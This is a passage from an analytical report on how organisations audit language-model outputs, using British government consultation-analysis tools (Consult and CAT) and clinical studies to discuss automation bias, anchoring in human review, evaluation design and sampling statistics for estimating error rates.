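*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written during ordinary clinical work by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient and by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the chatbot's text. This doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake, because a doctor could accept a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot and write it up in their own words.

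### Do people want to check?

Someone who trusts a model's output has little reason to open the source. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, about their trust in a GPT-4o tool for writing literature reviews. The tool finds papers, answers questions about them and drafts the review, stopping at three points until the researcher approves the work so far. After trying it for about 15 minutes, participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

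Of the 63 people, 22 (35%) rated their trust in the tool at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 reported low trust. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30). Nobody had finished a review, and the study did not measure how accurate the drafts were, so the high ratings were based on first impressions.

Islam and colleagues note that this is evidence about attitudes. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three built-in ones, in which case a 4 or 5 is not especially alarming. About 70% of participants also wanted more opportunities to step in manually. The checkpoints still have a design problem, because one click satisfies each of them and the software records an approval whether or not the researcher has read anything.

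### Do a person and a model do better together?

Catching errors helps only if the reviewer does not spoil even more correct outputs along the way. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its wrong outputs that end up right after review, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that end up wrong. Then:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Review improves on the model alone only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *as*. CORA's accuracy (*a*) was 87.5%, and the dermatologists corrected about 34% of its mistakes (*r*) but spoiled about 10% of its correct answers (*s*). They gained 4 points on the mistakes and lost 9 on the correct answers, so they scored 82.6%, less than CORA would have scored alone. The condition gets stricter as models improve. A reviewer who repairs 70% of errors can spoil almost 8% of correct outputs without lowering overall accuracy when the model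 is 90% accurate, but only 0.7% when it is 99% accurate.

The dermatologists were not unusual. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, which means the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. The team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

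The results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. The AI-alone comparisons also come from a small and possibly unusual subset. The meta-analysis itself relied on language-model analytics. AI agents screened the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

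In clinical trials, doctors using AI have mostly not done clearly better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two later trials, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

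In contrast, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they must have done more than copy its answers. A person and a model can therefore do better together than either does alone, but this may not hold in every organisation.

Most of these experiments measured average accuracy in tasks where the person made the decision and the AI gave advice. In output review, the model produces the answer first, and the organisation may care far more about a few serious errors than the average. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops the worst mistakes could still be worth having. To know whether review improves its outputs, an organisation has to measure them before and after review. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis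 did not measure the AI alone.

### What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is an example of "cognitive forcing", which means making people stop and think for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, and Islam and colleagues note that users like it less than quicker interfaces. It does not fully solve the problem. The dermatologists and the teaching experts both committed to an answer first, but the dermatologists still gave up 17 correct answers, and the teaching experts mostly ignored the advice, whether it was good or bad.

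For language-model analytics the main drawback is time. A reviewer who must choose the themes in a consultation response before seeing the model's choice has done the whole job by hand, and the model has saved nothing. Deciding first is therefore more realistic for a sample of outputs or for the most serious decisions. (Auditors use the same method to stop the model's answer from influencing their scores.)

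Lighter prompts take less effort, but their effects depend on the wording. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts in AI-assisted writing, where some of the model's plans and drafts contained errors. People accepted flawed drafts least often when they received a prompt called "Assumptions" and most often when they received one called "WhatIf". Adding a thoughtful-looking question to a review screen could therefore make review worse, and an organisation would need to test the question to know whether it had.

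Links to sources shorten the search for evidence when people check summaries and extracted facts. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when doctors judged that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they judged that none did. But doctors who had initially been right gave up their answer more often when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept their answer in 8 of 23 such decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. This shows how a reviewer can read a source and become more confident in a mistake. The groups are small, and because every doctor saw citations, the study does not measure the effect of adding links.

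Explanations have a mixed record. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. Checking a theme label is probably easy enough when the relevant sentence is highlighted. An explanation of why a summary left something out is much harder to check. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with a decision aid for choosing manoeuvres, people followed the aid on 75.3% of the trials where it was right and 56.6% where it was wrong. Increasing the aid's transparency made no significant difference.

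Feedback may decide whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies. When people received explanations and also learned how their decisions turned out, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone, but when people received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse. Because this compares different studies, other differences between them may explain the gap. Office reviewers seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and then tells the screener about them. An organisation could similarly plant known errors among its model's outputs, which would also let it measure what share of them reviewers catch.

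Another option is to show people arguments for both possible answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw these arguments were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong than those who saw no arguments. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and they found no evidence that people who consulted the model were more accurate overall than the model alone.

Training does not guarantee that people will catch a model's mistakes. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown how much worse the doctors would have done without the course.

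The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It matters what people are accountable for, because a manager who counts only closed cases rewards speed rather than accuracy.

A more direct approach is to warn reviewers about particular outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).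 The effect could range from barely useful to large, and the trial cannot show how much the benchmark figure and the rating each contributed. The rating also depends on the other models detecting the mistake.

Software can also hide the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions from clinicians limited the harm from bad advice but led them to miss more cases that needed attention. On the part of the test where the AI's predictions were accurate, clinicians who saw all of them improved from 76% to 81%, while the AI scored 91%, so even these clinicians left much of the good advice unused.

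Checking a model's work can take more time than the model saves. In one of the trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer over them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than writing their own. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so staff had more text to review than before.

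## How is an evaluation audit designed and scored?

Setting up an evaluation audit is harder than counting the model's errors. Auditors first have to choose which outputs to test, write down what counts as an error and find people to supply the right answers. A careless choice at any of these steps can inflate the score.

Two British tools show how this works in practice. Both identify themes in the free-text answers to each consultation question, then label each answer with the themes it mentions. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. Incubator for AI, a team inside government, built Consult. Both teams published enough detail, including some awkward results, for outsiders to work out where the scores come from.

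### Choosing what to test

An audit should start from the decision it will inform. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that members of an international network of evaluators agree that evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before building it. For Consult's largest audit, the decision was whether the Department for Work and Pensions should let the tool analyse every response to Pathways to Work, the department's consultation on disability benefits and employment support. Officials mainly wanted to know which themes came up most, so some wrong ticks were acceptable. If they had wanted to find and contact everyone who described an emergency, each missed tick would have mattered.

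The next design choice is the unit that the auditor marks right or wrong, which could be a theme on the list, a whole response or a single tick. Suppose a question has 22 themes and a response mentions two of them. A model that ticks nothing gets 20 of the 22 boxes right, or 91%, even though it has missed both themes. CAT's 93% agreement with people on boxes in its blind test is therefore much less impressive than it sounds.

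The population is every output that the decision covers, and it can be hard to define. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses. About 88% came through two campaign surveys and only 1,605 through the official website. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 32 website responses, so an auditor who cares about those should sample each route separately. The Commission's experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies and regulators, and dealt separately with two more campaigns that had not followed the questionnaire, so an accuracy figure for Consult doesn't cover everything that the Commission received.

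The Pathways to Work audit began before the consultation closed, and later responses might have raised different points. After the closing date, a reviewer checked another 200 responses to each of the 17 questions, and Consult's F1 was 0.849, slightly higher than the 0.816 in the main audit. The tool can also change during the audit. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests testing a "frozen snapshot" and merging it with the live version later, because developers are often unwilling to stop work for an audit.

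### The marking guide and the reference labels

A marking guide defines each label and sets rules for difficult cases in advance. The Scottish Government's consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures lacked a clear rule for the label "Other". Reviewers could tick it for a relevant answer that fitted none of the themes, and they used it 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Incubator for AI asked the reviewers why and found that they had sometimes identified a missing theme, sometimes wanted somewhere to put negative comments, and sometimes overlooked an existing theme. Only the missing themes count against Consult, but the 793 uses include all three kinds of case.

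To write the guide for one of CAT's test questions, two researchers at the Department for Transport read 50 responses and drew up a list of themes. They labelled the next 50 independently, discussed any new themes and added them. Their agreement on a sample of 50, measured by kappa, was 0.77, which they considered good enough for one of them to label the rest alone.

For two other questions, each researcher labelled one in full and then reviewed 10% of the other's work. Their agreement rose to 0.99. These questions may have been easier, but I suspect the method explains much of the rise, because it is easier to approve a colleague's reasonable answer than to reach the same one independently.

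The other eight questions in CAT's blind test came from the Alan Turing Institute, which paid crowd-workers to answer them and trained others to label the answers. Three people labelled each response, and a theme counted as correct if at least two of them had ticked it. A majority vote corrects a mistake made by one labeller, but not a misunderstanding shared by two. In *Comparing human vs. machine-assisted analysis to develop a new approach*, three researchers also set the reference labels, for 5,196 comments about cardiac arrests around the time of surgery, before running the software.

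### CAT with its answers hidden and in view

In a blind evaluation, the human labellers do not see the model's answer. The Department for Transport ran one on 11 questions with about 9,100 responses. CAT used themes that people had drawn up, so this part of the evaluation tested only how well it assigned themes to responses. Its F1 score averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the questions.

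The non-blind evaluation used real consultations. Social researchers reviewed CAT's ticks on 720 responses to seven questions and changed any they disagreed with. The department then scored the original ticks against the corrected ones, which gave an F1 of 0.93.

The department also tested the lists of themes in both ways. In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75%), with another model judging which themes matched. In the live consultations, officials read a random sample of responses, using a sample-size calculator, and edited CAT's list. Across 32 questions, about 90% of the themes on the final lists had been on CAT's original lists.

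| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Listing themes: recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Listing themes: precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ticking themes: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ticking themes: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Ticking themes: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring, the tendency to stay with an answer already seen, could raise the non-blind scores. It would raise precision far more than recall, which is the pattern in the table. People who started without CAT's answers left out many of the themes that CAT included, but those who saw a plausible tick seldom removed it.

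A more favourable explanation is that someone labelling from scratch may overlook a theme, then recognise it as correct after seeing it in CAT's output. In that case, the non-blind labels are better and the blind test underrates CAT. The scores alone can't show whether a reviewer noticed a real oversight or just deferred to CAT.

The datasets also differ, so the gap of 18 points does not measure anchoring alone. Crowd-workers supplied most of the blind labels, while social researchers checked the live ones. An official had already reviewed the live themes, which may have made them clearer. Six of the seven live questions came from a consultation on driving-test bookings, and the department had upgraded the model by then.

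On the three blind questions that the department's own researchers labelled, CAT's F1 averaged 0.82, so the choice of labellers might account for 7 of the 18 points. Those questions came from a call for ideas on transport strategy, and the department also tested CAT's lists of themes for that exercise in live use. The lists averaged 0.75 for recall and 0.60 for precision in the blind test, and 0.84 and 0.89 in the live test. Precision therefore still differed when the subject was the same, although the live test covered 19 questions and far more responses. The live scoring was also stricter in one respect, since a theme counted as wrong even if an official changed only its title.

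To measure anchoring properly, an auditor would have reviewers score the same set of responses but show the model's ticks to only a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. Any difference in average score between the two groups, beyond chance, would then come from seeing the ticks.

### Compared with which people?

An F1 of 0.75 means little without a human score on the same task, and the result can depend on which human score is used. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a November 2024 test in which two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions. A senior adviser supplied the reference answers. The model matched the senior adviser's themes exactly 62% of the time, which was below the two advisers' 70–73% but equal to the rate at which they matched each other.

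CAT's results also depend on the baseline. On all eight crowd-worker questions, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other (the overall kappas were mostly around 0.5). On the one blind question where the department compared two of its own researchers, their kappa was 0.77 and CAT's was 0.60. The department says that CAT generally matches or exceeds the agreement between people, and notes this exception. But crowd-workers labelled 8,498 of the 8,598 responses behind its combined figure. The exception covers only 50 responses, but it is the more relevant comparison for a department deciding whether to replace its own researchers.

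Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other can be real evidence of quality. Suppose two people each get 20% of yes/no labels wrong, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that gets 10% wrong, again independently, agrees with either person more often:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

So under these conditions, the higher agreement shows that the model makes fewer errors. This doesn't hold if the people have seen the model's answers, because their errors are no longer independent of the model's.

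### Consult's three evaluations

Reviewers saw Consult's ticks in all three of its main evaluations, and could save them unchanged or edit them.

| | Scottish cosmetic procedures | Water Commission | Pathways to Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses left unchanged | 60% | 64–69% | 73% |
| F1, Consult and reviewer | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.816 |
| F1, two reviewers | not measured | 0.74 | 0.710 |
| Two reviewers identical | not measured | 55% | 65% |

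In the Scottish evaluation, six experts divided just over 2,000 responses between them. Each response had only one reviewer, so the evaluation produced no human baseline. Incubator for AI instead used one from an earlier, unpublished evaluation of a different consultation, in which two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81. Consult's F1 in the Scottish evaluation was slightly lower, at 0.76.

The Water Commission evaluation had two groups of reviewers. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government press release, reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. *Insights*, a list of the team's evaluations, gives the like-for-like figures, with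 64–69% of responses left unchanged.

One group left Consult's ticks unchanged for 64% of responses, the other did so for 69%, and at least one did for 83%, so both did for 64 + 69 − 83 = 50%. The groups agreed with each other on 55% of responses. Nearly all of their agreement therefore consisted of accepting Consult's answer, and they independently chose the same different answer for only about 5% of responses.

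Pathways to Work was much bigger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses in two phases. Two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 in the second. Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's labels matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' labels matched each other.

### Does Consult agree with people better than they do?

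A small calculation shows how far anchoring could produce that result. Suppose reviewers accept Consult's ticks without really judging them in a share *q* of cases, and otherwise decide as if they had never seen the ticks. Let *a* be how often an independent reviewer would exactly match Consult, and *h* how often two independent reviewers would match each other. Then:

Consult matches a reviewer = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

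two reviewers match = *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*a* + (1 − *q*)²*h*

The *q*² term covers cases where two reviewers both wave a response through and so give the same answer. Waving responses through raises Consult's agreement with reviewers more than the reviewers' agreement with each other, because one careless reviewer is enough to create a match with Consult, while an automatic match between reviewers takes two. If *a* and *h* are equal, so that Consult is exactly as good as another person, Consult still scores higher whenever reviewers wave any responses through.

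The published figures are 73% for Consult and a reviewer and 65% for two reviewers. Several combinations produce them:

| Waved through (*q*) | Consult and an independent reviewer (*a*) | Two independent reviewers (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 65% |
| 20% | 66% | 62% |
| 30% | 61% | 62% |
| 40% | 55% | 63% |

If reviewers accepted the ticks on the screen without thinking for fewer than about 30% of responses, Consult agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. Above that share, it did worse. Nobody measured the true share, and real anchoring isn't all-or-nothing, because a reviewer can think about a response and still lean towards the ticks.

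The median review took 19 seconds. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in under ten seconds, leaving a few seconds to compare the text with the list of themes. That is probably enough time to judge the themes already ticked, but barely enough to find a missing one. But reviewers were not just clicking through. They spent longer on longer responses, and even reviews of under five seconds changed 0.40 themes on average.

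The comparison has another weakness, unrelated to anchoring. The 0.710 agreement between reviewers comes from the first phase, and the 0.816 for Consult comes from the second. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases, and clearer themes could have raised agreement for everybody.

An annex on responses from a campaign website shows how much the results can depend on the phase. In the first phase, Consult's F1 against the two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers themselves. In the second phase, it was 0.86 against a single reviewer. The only comparison within one phase therefore puts Consult slightly behind the reviewers, whereas comparing the 0.86 with the 0.48 would wrongly suggest that it was far more consistent than people. The low first-phase scores also show that reviewers who could see Consult's ticks were capable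 of rejecting them, which is evidence against very strong anchoring.

The Water Commission's figures are better evidence in this respect because both groups appear to have reviewed the same output, although they still saw the ticks. If Consult was exactly as good as a person, then by the same formulas a *q* of about 34% would be enough to explain the result.

The claim that Consult beats human agreement is unproven, though this doesn't mean that Consult is bad at the job. Labelling a blind subset of 1,000 responses from scratch would have tested the claim and, at two minutes each, taken about 33 hours. The 104,738 reviews in the two phases would add up to about 550 hours at the median time.

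### What the reviewers changed

Reviewers in the second phase of Pathways to Work made about three additions for every removal. Incubator for AI thinks that people include themes more readily than Consult does. This is less convincing as a general rule about people, because in CAT's blind test people starting from a blank page ticked fewer themes than the model, though Consult is a different tool and may well include themes less readily than CAT. The screen could also explain the imbalance. Leaving a doubtful tick in place takes no effort, so the removals probably understate the number of wrong ticks. An addition requires the reviewer to notice something that is not on the screen and act on it. The additions are therefore fairly good evidence that reviewers were reading, although quick reviewers may have missed more.

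One question from the Scottish evaluation shows what such changes do to the scores. Consult ticked 960 themes in total. Reviewers removed 148 and added 216, so 812 of the original ticks survived in a final set of 1,028. Pooled across the question, that gives:

precision = 812 / 960 = 0.85

recall = 812 / 1,028 = 0.79

The errors were concentrated in two themes. Reviewers removed 84 of Consult's 318 ticks for theme A. For theme B, they removed 18 of its 277 ticks and added 70. An auditor who sees this can rewrite the definitions of those two themes rather than distrust the whole list of themes.

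Those changes also swapped the two most common themes. Consult counted 318 mentions of A and 277 of B, while the reviewers counted 250 of A and 329 of B, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from each. The evaluation describes the top three themes as unchanged, which is true of the set but not the order.

In Pathways to Work, only 4 of the 140 themes moved more than two places in the rankings. This is reassuring for a department that wants to know the main themes, but a ranking can be right even when the counts are wrong. Suppose three themes have 600, 400 and 250 mentions and a tool misses a fifth of each. It reports 480, 320 and 200, which leaves the order unchanged. Additions spread across many themes likewise have little effect on the order. Incubator for AI also left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because tiny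 changes can move them many places.

How closely a tool matches the order of themes by count depends a lot on how far apart the counts are. CAT had similar F1 scores on two blind questions, 0.71 and 0.73, but its rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.51 on the first and 0.96 on the second. Two-thirds of the themes in the first question had nearly equal counts, so small errors were enough to change their order.

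### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark is useful only if the auditor sets it before seeing the score. The Scottish evaluation says that there is no agreed definition of a good F1 score, cites websites that put the threshold anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and describes 0.76 as close to even the highest standard. Almost any respectable score would have passed with a range that wide.

*i.AI's approach to evaluation* describes a better method, which medical researchers call non-inferiority testing. It tests whether the new process is at least as good as the old one, within a margin fixed in advance. If two people have an F1 of 0.71 and the margin is 0.05, the tool passes when the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.66. The margin should reflect how much extra error the department would accept in return for the time saved. The comparison works only if the human and the tool are given the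 same responses and themes, and the human can't see the tool's answers.

The Pathways to Work evaluation named the agreement between reviewers as its baseline, but gave no margin. With a margin of 0.05, Consult's first-phase score of 0.46 on the campaign responses would have been close enough to the reviewers' 0.48, and its score of 0.42 would have fallen just short, before allowing for uncertainty. Without a margin, Incubator for AI ran the next phase, got 0.86 and called the findings "sufficiently encouraging". That judgement may have been right, but a rule written beforehand would have made it easier to believe.

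The audit plan should state how to score responses for which the model and the reviewer both select no themes, because F1 is undefined for them. Incubator for AI drops these responses. The Department for Transport counts them as perfect scores, which raised CAT's non-blind result by one point. That effect is small, but it could be large in a consultation where many people write "no comment".

### Checking who bears the errors

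An audit should also report scores by subgroup, because a tool can score well on average and still work badly for one group. For Pathways to Work, the obvious group to check was disabled people. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for respondents who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers also chose "None of the above" at almost the same rate for both groups (4.41% and 4.39%), which suggests that the list of themes covered disabled people's concerns about as well as anyone else's. These figures come from tens of thousands of reviews, so they are good evidence against a large difference. However, as with the main score, reviewers may have accepted doubtful ticks, and doing so in both groups could have hidden a difference between them.

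The Department for Transport checked CAT against blind labels, which avoids that problem. It used 3,612 answers from about 1,200 people and tested whether F1 varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in F1. Scores were about 3 points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. They were about 1 point lower for people whose main language was not English, but that difference could be due to chance.

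The participants in that test were poorly suited to addressing the department's main worry, that CAT might misread unusual or poor English. They all came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, so they were comfortable writing English online. Only 11 were aged 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse. The test also started from themes written by people, so it could not show whether CAT overlooks some groups' concerns when it writes the themes itself.

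Subgroups can also be defined by answer length. In Scottish reviews that took under five seconds, answers averaged 12 words and reviewers made an average of 0.07 changes, compared with 138 words and 1.10 changes in reviews that took over a minute. Longer answers contain more themes, so we would expect more changes, but organisations and people with direct experience also tend to set out their case in longer answers. Reporting F1 by length would show whether the tool handles long answers as well as short ones.

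## How many outputs must be checked, and can the sample correct the results?

An auditor who finds 20 mistakes in 400 outputs knows the error rate for those 400. Another 400 might have contained 14 mistakes or 27, so the rate across all the outputs is still uncertain. The uncertainty depends mostly on how many outputs the auditor picks and how. The same sample can also correct the totals an organisation reports, provided the auditor picked it at random.

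### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For an error rate *p* in *n* randomly chosen outputs, the usual formula is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 20 errors in 400, *p* is 5% and the margin is 2.1 points, so the true rate probably lies between 2.9% and 7.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, because *n* is under a square root. (The formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a handful of errors. Statistical software has exact methods for that case.)

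The formula does not include the total number of outputs. Strictly, the margin should be multiplied by √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *N* is the total, but this rarely matters. The factor is 0.98 for 400 checks out of 10,000 outputs and almost exactly 1 for 400 out of a million. The margin is therefore nearly the same for both sets, although the auditor has read 4% of the smaller and 0.04% of the larger.

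Checking a fixed 10% of outputs is a poor rule. For a consultation with 200 responses, it means 20 checks, and finding one error among them is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to nearly 25%. With 100,000 responses, the same rule requires 10,000 checks and gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is more precise than most decisions require.

A better way to choose the number of checks is to work backwards from the decision. Suppose a department will use a tool only if the upper end of the interval for its error rate is below 5%, and the true rate is 3%. About 280 checks would give a margin of 2 points, so the tool would fail whenever the sample rate came out above 3%, which would happen roughly half the time. For a four-in-five chance of passing, the department needs about 570 checks.

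These numbers are counts of responses, not of individual ticks. If a model misreads a sarcastic response, it may get five themes wrong at once, so 15 ticks on one response contain much less information than 15 ticks on different responses.

### The rule of three

If the sample contains no errors at all, the formula gives 0% plus or minus nothing, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

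(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a sample of 300 outputs with no errors still allows an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong outputs in 100,000. A sample of 20 with no errors allows about 14%. The rule also applies to a dip sample of live cases, such as asylum summaries.

It also assumes that the checkers notice every error. The teaching experts in the *EduPanel* experiment objected to only 44% of the planted errors. If checkers catch 44% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3 / (300 × 0.44), or about 2.3%, even if they find none in a sample of 300.

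### Sampling for rare or costly errors

Suppose a council's model reads 10,000 letters and flags 200 as emergencies. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about eight flagged letters, too few to estimate reliably how often the flags are wrong. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the letters into groups and sampling each separately.

Suppose the auditor checks 100 flagged letters and 300 unflagged ones. Twenty of the flagged letters are false alarms, which suggests about 40 among all 200. Three of the unflagged letters are emergencies the model missed, which suggests about 98 misses among all 9,800. The overall error rate is therefore about 138 in 10,000, or 1.4%. Dividing the 23 errors by the 400 checks would give 5.8%, which is too high because the auditor deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged letters, where errors are more common.

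The estimate of 98 is shaky, since it rests on three letters that each stand for about 33. The true number of misses could be anywhere from about 20 to 280. To narrow this down, the auditor can look harder where misses are likely to be. Perhaps 800 of the unflagged letters contain words such as "gas" or "tonight". A standard rule, Neyman allocation, gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels:

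checks in a group ∝ *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

If the auditor guesses that 20% of the flags are wrong, that 10% of the letters with urgent words are missed emergencies, and that 0.1% of the rest are, 400 checks divide up like this:

| | Letters | Simple random sample | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 8 | 53 |
| Unflagged, urgent words | 800 | 32 | 159 |
| Unflagged, no urgent words | 9,000 | 360 | 188 |

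Wrong guesses waste some checks but don't bias the result, as long as the auditor weights each group by its real size. Even a good allocation can't rule out missed emergencies. If all 188 letters checked from the last group were clean, by the rule of three there could still be about 140 misses among the 9,000. A council that can't accept that number needs a different safeguard, such as a phone line for emergencies.

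### Why CAT's users read 120 responses

The Department for Transport gives CAT's users a calculator to work out how many responses they should read when checking CAT's list of themes. For a question with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses, the recommended number is 120.

The reasoning is similar to the rule of three. A random response has a 95% chance of not mentioning a theme that appears in 5% of responses. The chance that 120 responses all fail to mention it is:

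0.95^120 ≈ 0.0021

If the 15 themes appear independently of each other, the chance that every one of them shows up at least once is:

(1 − 0.0021)^15 ≈ 0.97

Even if the themes are not independent, the chance of missing at least one is at most 15 × 0.0021, or about 3%.

The department simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of themes and responses and recorded whether a sample of a given size contained at least 95% of the themes. It then fitted a statistical model to the results, which gave a sample size of 120. The direct calculation gives a similar figure of 111 responses for the department's target of 95% confidence.

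The 5% minimum matters much more, as the department acknowledges. If each theme appears in only 2% of responses, a sample of 120 has about a 9% chance of missing any given theme, and the chance of seeing all 15 falls to 25%. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise a theme every time it appears. If they overlook it in a third of the responses that mention it, the chance of finding all 15 drops from 97% to 77%. The department sensibly treats 120 as a starting point and tells users to keep reading if new themes are still appearing.

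A sample of this size is suitable for checking the list, but not for measuring how common each theme is. For a theme in 5% of responses, the margin of error would be 3.9 points. The department suggests that a formal review of CAT's ticks can be optional, partly because it reports theme frequencies with bootstrap intervals. Bootstrapping redraws the dataset many times to see how much the result changes. When applied only to the model's ticks, it shows how the frequencies might vary with a different set of respondents, but someone has to check the ticks to find out whether the model ticks a theme too often.

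### How labelling errors become false findings

Errors that differ between groups do more damage as a dataset grows. In the earlier example, the model missed half the southern complaints, so it reported 20% for the north and 10% for the south when the true share was 20% in both.

A larger dataset makes this false finding look more convincing. With 50 letters from each region, the gap would probably not be statistically significant, but with 500 from each, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times.

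Errors can also hide a real difference. If the model misses a share *m* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, at the same rates in both groups, then:

reported gap = true gap × (1 − *m* − *f*)

If *m* is 20% and *f* is 10%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7, and a test might no longer detect it.

The "LLM hacking" study measured how often conclusions change when a model's labels replace human ones. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both human and model labels and compared the conclusions. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

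GPT-4o, the best model, led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This figure is the average of two error rates. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, compared with the 5% that researchers normally tolerate. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, barely better than the 53% that random labels would have given.

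Even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so half the time. Agreement between the human labellers did not predict this risk, so a task that people find easy is not necessarily safe to give to a model.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A result counts as wrong even if it is just short of significance with human labels and just past it with the model's, and the risk of error was highest near that threshold. About half the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, which may not resemble the questions researchers usually ask. The models are also old as of late 2026. But the study found substantial error rates far from the threshold too, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the Llama model's risk by only 5 points.

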